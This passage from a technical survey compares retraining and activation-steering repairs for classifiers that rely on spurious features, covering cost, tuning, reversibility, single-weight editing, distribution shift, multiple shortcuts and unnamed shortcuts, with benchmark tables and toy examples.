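3. Look for clusters, and decide which of them show the model using a shortcut.

This worked reliably only on Squares, where the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for gender on either version of CelebA Blond, because the heatmaps often clustered by background colour instead. On one version of Camelyon17, a black bar across a few tissue images formed a cluster and obscured the difference in tint between hospitals. Such patterns may be real shortcuts, but they weren't the ones the researchers wanted to repair.

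SpRAy also took a lot of human work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never found usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could get the same results.

### Computing the repair

Delzer and Bender also describe how long each repair took on their small datasets, most of which had 800 training images.

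| Repair | Computation |
|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Seconds to find a pattern vector, then one to two minutes of fine-tuning |
| DFR | A few passes through 32 images |
| Group DRO | Usually several hundred passes through the training data, sometimes over 1,000, but under two hours |
| RR-ClArC | Sometimes over 200 passes, each 10% to 100% slower than in standard training |
| CFKD | Training an image generator, making four altered versions of each image, then up to 20 passes to retrain the head |

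CFKD, which had the best average results, also took the most computing time. Using group DRO from the start would have saved some time, but Delzer and Bender estimate that it would still have taken longer than standard training, which usually converged well before 300 passes.

The gap between group DRO and DFR would probably be larger on a bigger dataset, because group DRO runs and updates the whole network on every pass. A repair that freezes the backbone, as DFR does, runs each image through the network only once, stores the representations, and fits a new head to them very quickly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that training its repair took between 2 and 16 seconds in total, depending on the dataset.

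### Computing at each use

Retraining adds no computation when the model runs, because the new weights simply replace the old ones. Steering adds some, but usually very little.

Removing one direction from the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 passes to its head takes about 4,000 multiplications, half for the dot product and half for scaling the direction before subtracting it. A full pass through the network takes about 4 billion, so the edit adds roughly one millionth to the computation.

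Editing throughout a network takes more computation. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers and represents an image as 197 lists of 768 numbers. Removing a direction from every list twice per layer, as Gupta and colleagues do, takes about 7 million multiplications, which is only about 0.04% of a full pass through the model.

A sparse autoencoder takes more computation because it rewrites the whole representation. With 16,384 units, encoding and decoding 2,048 numbers takes about 67 million multiplications, or 1.7% of a pass through ResNet-50. *SegDebias* (2025), a repair for CLIP, needs no retraining or prior knowledge of the spurious feature, but it has to segment each image, which could take far more computation than removing a direction.

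### Tuning with two validation images

P-ClArC takes only one to two minutes to run, but it has many settings to tune. Delzer and Bender considered 13 positions for the projection, two classes to take examples from, two kinds of direction and three ways to summarize the activations, for a total of 156 combinations. Trying them all would take about three to five hours, longer than any single run of group DRO. Group DRO needed only its regularization strength tuned, and DFR had no settings beyond those of ordinary training.

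A large search also makes it easier to pick a bad model by luck. Suppose a dataset's rare group has two validation images, and every setting produces a model that classifies 30% of that group correctly. Each model has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If the results were independent, about 14 of 156 models would have a perfect validation score on the rare group.

On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, Delzer and Bender got the highest validation accuracy with the projection at layer 1, but the highest test accuracy with it at layer 6. On Squares, validation and test accuracy were highest at the same layer, probably because two examples can represent a group well when the features are so simple.

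People also can't simply reuse a layer that worked on similar data. The best layer was 4 on the symmetric version of CelebA Blond and 6 on the asymmetric one. Projecting at layer 1 helped slightly on the asymmetric version but did more harm than at any other position on the symmetric one.

Choosing among repaired models can be a bigger problem than estimating the direction. Delzer and Bender ran RR-ClArC on the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling with poor labels from SpRAy. One of the 20 models with the best validation scores did about as well on test images as the best model they found with true labels, but its validation score didn't distinguish it from the others. Someone who can label a few more rare examples might therefore gain more by using them for validation than for estimating the direction.

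### Undoing a repair

People usually apply steering with a hook, a small piece of code that changes a layer's activations while the model runs. Switching off the hook restores the original model exactly. The other repairs can also be undone if someone keeps the old weights. The table shows what to keep for a ResNet-50 with two classes, assuming 4 bytes per number.

| Repair | How to undo it | What to keep |
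|---|---|---|
| Steering hook | Switch it off | Nothing |
| Last-layer retraining | Put the old head back | About 4,100 numbers (16 kilobytes) |
| Retraining the whole network | Load the old checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights) | About 24 million numbers (94 megabytes) |
| Editing one weight | Write the old value back | One number and its position |

Last-layer retraining is as reversible as steering if the original last layer was saved. Full retraining can also be undone if the original weights were saved, but switching back and forth means loading another network or keeping both in memory. Without a saved copy, more training won't recover the original weights exactly.

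Some repairs combine an edit with retraining, so switching off the edit doesn't restore the original model. Delzer and Bender, for example, fine-tuned layers after a P-ClArC projection, and those layers adapted to the edited activations. Undoing this repair would also require the layers' old weights.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, propose a repair that is particularly easy to undo. It changes one weight per class in the head:

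1. Copy the model and give the copy a new head that predicts the spurious feature, such as water or land. Train only this head.
2. Score each connection in the new head by its activations and gradients, favouring connections that matter specifically for the spurious feature.
3. Find the highest-scoring connection and change the corresponding weight in the original head.

If w is the list of weights for a class and wⱼ is the chosen weight, the full edit replaces wⱼ with

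f(wⱼ) = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

This makes the classifier's new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. Because that is often too strong, a setting r between 0 and 1 mixes the new value with the old:

new weight = r × f(wⱼ) + (1 − r) × wⱼ

In the toy model, the head's weights are (1, 2), and the second is for the background. The full edit changes the background weight from 2 to −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1, so water counts as evidence for a landbird. With r = 2/3, the new weight is 0, so the head ignores the background and classifies all four groups correctly.

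Hakemi and colleagues tested the edit with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs. In the MetaShift training images, the cats are with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both with shelves. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
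| Single-weight editing | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |

The Waterbirds result is surprisingly good, because changing one weight only adds a multiple of one activation to the class score. The edit can work this well only if a single activation tracks the background closely. On CelebA, where the edit did less well, Hakemi and colleagues found that the spurious features were more entangled with other features. They also tried to remove single digits from a model that sorts digits into odd and even. This failed for 3, probably because it shares most of its features with 8.

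They say the method needs no group labels, but it does need labels for the spurious feature. For CelebA, they trained the copy's head with gender labels for all 202,599 images. Together with the hair colour labels, these give the group of every image.

Choosing r also requires group labels. Hakemi and colleagues search for the value of r beyond which average accuracy would fall too much or a different group would have the lowest accuracy. If they used test images for this search, the reported accuracies would be too high, so a replication with a separate validation set would be useful.

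### What steering adds, and its drawbacks

The main advantage of steering over a stored head is that a user can edit any layer, change the strength of the edit at any time, and apply it to one input but not the next. Averaging the weights of the old and new heads also gives a repair of intermediate strength, but only at the last layer.

This flexibility matters because a spurious feature can still be useful evidence. For example, Hakemi and colleagues note that a seagull is easier to recognize over the sea. A user might want the model to consider the background in ordinary wildlife photographs but ignore it in edited ones.

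One drawback of steering is that the shortcut stays in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit. Retraining the head replaces the weights that relied on the shortcut but leaves the backbone unchanged. Even retraining the whole network may not remove the information. For example, a linear classifier could still predict gender from the group DRO model's representations.

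The hook also has to be present wherever the model runs. If another team copies only the weights, or converts the model to run on a phone without the hook, the repair is lost. The model would still work, and its average accuracy might hardly change, so the team should measure worst-group accuracy again after each conversion. If the edit is linear and applied just before the head, the team can avoid the problem by building the edit into the head's weights.

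Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that offer the model only through an online service usually don't provide. Last-layer retraining is similarly limited because it requires the final representations and a way to replace the head. Users of such a service may have to rely on prompting or on any fine-tuning the company offers.

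## Which repair holds up when the data change?

Worst-group accuracy on a standard test set covers one kind of distribution shift, a change in how common each group is. Other shifts introduce new kinds of input. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses existing image collections to build benchmarks that test a model on subpopulations it never saw in training, as if a bird classifier trained on gulls had to recognize pelicans as birds.

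A repair that works for one type of change in the data may fail for another. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. The algorithms made models more accurate on neglected subgroups under some types of change but not others. Four cases are harder than a change in proportions: missing groups, inputs from a new source, several shortcuts at once, and a shortcut that nobody has identified.

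### When some groups are missing

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, DFR can't build a balanced set, as with the male professors and female nurses. Group DRO then has only two groups to compare, and they are the same as the two classes.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, created this situation by deleting the rare groups from three benchmarks. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings, using CLIP for the images. They then added a penalty that discourages the head from using named spurious concepts. These are the worst-group accuracies:

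| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on concepts from an earlier method, Lg | 50.4% | 8.3% | not tested |
| Penalty on concepts from their own method, BEE | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

Group DRO gave no improvement. It scored lower than standard training on Waterbirds, but both scores have error ranges of more than 5 points, so the difference isn't clear evidence of harm.

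BEE finds spurious concepts from the head's weights, so it doesn't need any examples that the model gets wrong:

1. Set each class's weights to CLIP's text embedding of the class name, then train the head on the images.
2. Collect phrases from captions of the training images, and drop those that describe the classes themselves.
3. Compare the embeddings of the remaining phrases with the trained weights. A phrase is suspicious if it is much closer to one class's weights than to another's.

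On Waterbirds, this picked out "bamboo" and "forest" for landbirds, and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. The penalty then pushes the head to treat each concept as equally typical of every class. With two classes, it is proportional to

((w₁ − w₂)·b)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two classes and b is the concept's embedding. If this is zero, deleting the direction b from every image embedding wouldn't change any answer. The penalty is therefore a way of getting the effect of directional ablation through training, with words supplying a direction that the images can't.

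Naming the concept isn't always enough. On CelebA the penalty barely helped, even though "man" was among the concepts that BEE found.

Missing groups are also a problem for concept removal. One class that appears on both backgrounds is enough to estimate a background direction, as with the benign skin lesions that Ahsan and colleagues used. If each class appears only on its own background, the background labels are identical to the class labels, so an eraser such as LEACE removes information about the class along with the background.

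Projection methods then need information from outside the training data. In the toy model, one pair of images showing the same bird on both backgrounds would be enough to find the background direction. Real pairs also differ in accidental ways, so averaging over several helps. If the background occupies k independent directions, at least k pairs are needed. Text prompts, pictures of empty scenery or a person's judgement of autoencoder units can replace the pairs.

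Retraining can also use such pairs. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) makes them by pasting birds onto the opposite background, for a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are perfectly correlated. Each round of training has two steps. One makes the network's class scores more similar for the two images in a pair. The other is an ordinary training step, which the method shrinks whenever the network classifies the two images differently in too many pairs.

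Worst-group accuracy was 37.9% with standard training, 83.9% with 40 pairs and 86.3% with 124. Using 1,208 pairs raised it only to 87.0%. GALS, which uses a language model to direct the network's attention to the bird, reached 56.7%.

However, a waterbird pasted onto land is an example of a missing group, and the method uses its class label. The result shows that a few dozen artificial examples can be enough, but it doesn't show that a model can do without any. The main comparison also leaves out DFR and group DRO trained on the same pairs, and they might have done well too.

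Surner and colleagues compare their method with a projection on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and class reverses at test time. No group is missing, but the shift is extreme. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Standard training reached 16.1%, projecting out directions estimated from pairs reached 69.3%, and training with pairs reached 72.8%. The projection figure comes from the projection method's original paper, so the 3.5-point difference is only a rough guide.

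Good pairs are harder to make when features are entangled. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change a person's gender but keep the hair colour. The edits often introduced other changes. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7% (standard deviation 8.1 points across runs), below the 81.1% they list for JTT, which needs no pairs.

### When the inputs come from a new source

A direction estimated from one hospital's images may not work on another's, because the same bandage can change the activations differently under different lighting or with a different camera. Delzer and Bender's Camelyon17 experiment varied how often a hospital's tint accompanied cancer but kept the same hospitals, so it doesn't test this.

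The most detailed evidence on whether directions transfer comes from language models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about a behaviour or opinion. They measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. They then applied vectors computed under one prompt while giving the model another, such as one with an added instruction to show more or less of the behaviour.

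The behaviours that were easiest to steer under the original prompt mostly remained the easiest after the prompt changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. But steering had a weaker effect on average after the change, especially for Qwen, and for some behaviours the effect largely disappeared.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

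Steering was unreliable even when the prompt did not change. For several behaviours, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Steering vectors can also depend on spurious features. Part of the variation between questions depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

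A steering vector may be unreliable if the activations used to compute it overlap between opposing behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked better when the two sets of activations were more clearly separated.

Data from several sources can also help. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits the direction for a concept into a part shared by all the sources and a part specific to each. Suppose, for example, that a bandage changes two activations by (2, 1) at one hospital and by (2, −1) at another. Deleting the first hospital's direction from the second hospital's activations would leave a change 80% as large as the original. Deleting the average direction, (1, 0), would leave 45% at either hospital.

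Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on autoencoder units and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. On average, these classifiers did worse than ones trained on the model's raw activations. One possible reason is that units can become too specific. For instance, a unit that seems to represent words starting with S may respond only to short ones. Replacing 30% of the words with dots during the autoencoder's training improved the average score by 1.5 points for Pythia 160M and 2.4 points for Gemma 2 2B, but classifiers trained on raw activations still did better. These tests involved reading information, not removing it, but muting an overly specific unit could also miss part of a shortcut in new data.

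Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted the examples used to compute steering directions for six behaviours in three language models. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10–20% of the examples, but could deteriorate badly when more were corrupted.

The type of error makes a difference. If a random share ε of the pairs have their labels swapped, the expected difference in means becomes

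(1 − 2ε) × the original difference

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its length but doesn't change its direction. This weakens steering by addition. Directional ablation rescales the vector to length 1, so only the extra noise should affect it. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm. When Anderson and colleagues replaced some examples with ones for another behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering with it began to produce the new behaviour. An average that gives less weight to outlying examples prevented most of the damage, except when the two behaviours were similar.

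Retraining doesn't automatically prepare a model for new inputs either. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary photographs, and replaced each test image's background with one from a random image. With standard training, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.2%. Their rebalancing method, described below, raised accuracy on the altered images only to 80.3%.

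Concepts can also guide training. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that vision transformers were more accurate on both familiar and shifted data when fine-tuned with masks of relevant concepts rather than masks of the whole object.

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, add a training penalty that encourages the network's activations to align with directions for medically relevant features. To find these directions, they paste lesions onto images of healthy tissue as positive examples, and healthy patches onto similar images as negative ones. Because both sets are edited, they differ mainly in the lesion. They report better accuracy on images of diabetic eye disease from outside the training distribution.

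None of these studies compares steering with retraining on the same new hospital, background or prompt style, so they can't show which approach transfers better.

### When there are several shortcuts

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues called this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma in 2023 and created the UrbanCars dataset to study it. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the two spurious features are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

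*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear classifier in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the right class. Suppose the core feature adds 1.5 and there are two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The background adds 2 when it has its usual value and subtracts 2 otherwise, and the watermark adds or subtracts 1 in the same way. The classifier is right if the total is positive.

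| Image | No repair | Remove watermark | Remove background | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts usual | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Unusual background | 0.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Unusual watermark | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both unusual | −1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Removing only the watermark creates a new error, because the watermark had been compensating for the misleading background. Removing only the background corrects every group, because the core feature then outweighs the watermark. In Alavi's model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm other groups. The arithmetic is the same for deleting a feature from the activations and for retraining the model to ignore it.

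Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. Training on images with varied backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds whose only unusual feature was the watermark. Training on images with varied watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds whose only unusual feature was the background. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% with no repair to 85.8% with varied watermarks, 93.4% with varied backgrounds and 98.2% with both.

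With more shortcuts, some groups become so rare that they are effectively missing. In another experiment, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to 8,000 training images of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. The expected number of images with all four misleading was 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was zero with standard training, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with DFR. Training on images in which all four shortcuts varied at random gave 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the core feature alone.

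A direct comparison of the two families comes from Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*. Their method, Evidence Reset, keeps the classifier's weights fixed. At a chosen layer, a separately trained module replaces the activations at the shortcut's location with an estimate of what they would be without it. These worst-group accuracies are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

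| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| DFR | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer ensemble | not tested | 72.1% |
| Removing the shortcut from the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Evidence Reset, one fixed layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset, layer chosen for each image | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues designed the last-layer ensemble, which combines several heads, for multiple shortcuts. Evidence Reset beat it by 5.2 points, and its lead over the other retraining methods was larger on UrbanCars than on Waterbirds.

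The comparison is unequal because Evidence Reset needs a mask marking the shortcut in every image, including test images, and the retraining methods don't. Training Evidence Reset's module requires pairs of images with and without the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a mask of the background also shows where the bird is. But the mask can't explain the whole result, because using the same mask to remove the shortcut from the image itself did worse than DFR.

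The depth of the edit also mattered. Past a certain point, typically about 60% of the way through the network, replacing activations at the shortcut's location no longer undid most of its effect, because the information had spread elsewhere. The best edit before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it. This finding applies to edits at particular positions in an image and may not apply to deleting a direction everywhere.

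### When nobody has named the shortcut

A model's training data aren't always enough to identify which features are spurious. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can fit identical data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Methods that search for unknown shortcuts therefore have to make assumptions, for example that the shortcuts can be identified from the model's mistakes.

A model may make no such mistakes on ordinary validation images. Păduraru and colleagues used BEE to examine a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and found that the model associated firemen with fire trucks. They generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen and no fire truck. The model classified 93.4% of them as fire trucks and recognized the peafowl in 5.3%, although it had recognized every peafowl pictured without firemen.

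Arefin and colleagues look for concepts in the images instead. Their method, **CoBalT**, has two stages:

1. Train a network without labels to divide each image into regions, such as a bird's head or the trees behind it, and sort similar regions into clusters.
2. Train a classifier on a sample that represents the clusters equally and, within each cluster, favours the classes that rarely appear there.

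A waterbird among trees then appears more often in training, even though nobody has labelled the trees.

Methods such as JTT still rely on group labels for validation, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA can collapse without them:

| Method | Validation with group labels | Validation without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CoBalT, stopping by average accuracy | not applicable | 81.1% |
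| CoBalT, stopping by inferred groups | not applicable | 89.2% |

Without group labels, JTT and Learning from Failure (which trains a second network on examples that are difficult for the first) both did worse than standard training, at 47.7%. A simpler substitute, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, may also work and needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective in their comparison of 20 algorithms.

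CoBalT assumes that core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image. This assumption fits a bird and its background better than a digit and its colour, and Arefin and colleagues found smaller benefits where the features overlap.

Alavi's method, PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn), tests whether an image classifier relies on suspected shortcuts. Its automatic version compares captions of images the classifier gets wrong with captions of images it classifies confidently, and a language model suggests what differs. PEEL then adds or removes each suspected feature and measures the change in the class score. If the change is larger than for irrelevant edits, PEEL retrains the classifier on edited images.

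The table compares worst-group accuracies with those of ShortcutProbe, which also needs no group labels, and DFR, which does need them. In Spawrious, the shortcut is the location shown in the picture.

| Dataset | Standard training | ShortcutProbe | PEEL, exact edits | PEEL, generated edits | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 85.6% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
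| CelebA | 44.8% | 82.4% | not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 55.1% | not available | 73.2% | 71.9% |

The exact edits came from tools that could swap the known shortcuts in each benchmark, so that column shows how well PEEL works when editing is already solved. The generated edits were much less effective, mainly because they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. ShortcutProbe was better on three datasets but gave no improvement on Spawrious, so neither method is consistently better.

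Editing mistakes can also greatly reduce accuracy. On the Waterbirds images with watermarks, Alavi varied only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Redundant shortcuts can also be hard to find. When Alavi gave a model eight of them, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A search based on changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight. Any search that removes one concept at a time and looks only for changed answers could have the same problem, whether the repair is steering or retraining.

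Some steering methods, including DIAL+ and the concept suppression of Vitry and colleagues, can also find unnamed shortcuts. Neither Arefin and colleagues nor Alavi tested such a method.

### Removing a direction only during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions from a language model's activations only during fine-tuning. The aim is to change what the model learns, so that it generalizes differently even after the directions are restored.

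The toy model shows why this could work. Suppose the head starts with weights (0, 0), and someone sets the background number to zero throughout training. The background can't affect the loss, so its weight gets no updates and stays at 0, while the weight for the bird grows. If the head ends at (1, 0), it will still ignore the background when the number is no longer set to zero.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests a related method, which blocks autoencoder units while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking units related to artifacts improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of units related to mortality made them worse. This is evidence that the benefit depends on which concepts are blocked, not just on how many units are.

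A model trained in this way needs no hook when it runs. The method can stop fine-tuning from adding a shortcut, but a model that already relies on one needs a different repair. In the toy model, if the head starts at (1, 2) instead of (0, 0), the background weight stays at 2 during training, and the shortcut returns as soon as the removal ends. Earlier layers might also learn to represent the background along another direction, as with fine-tuning around a P-ClArC projection.
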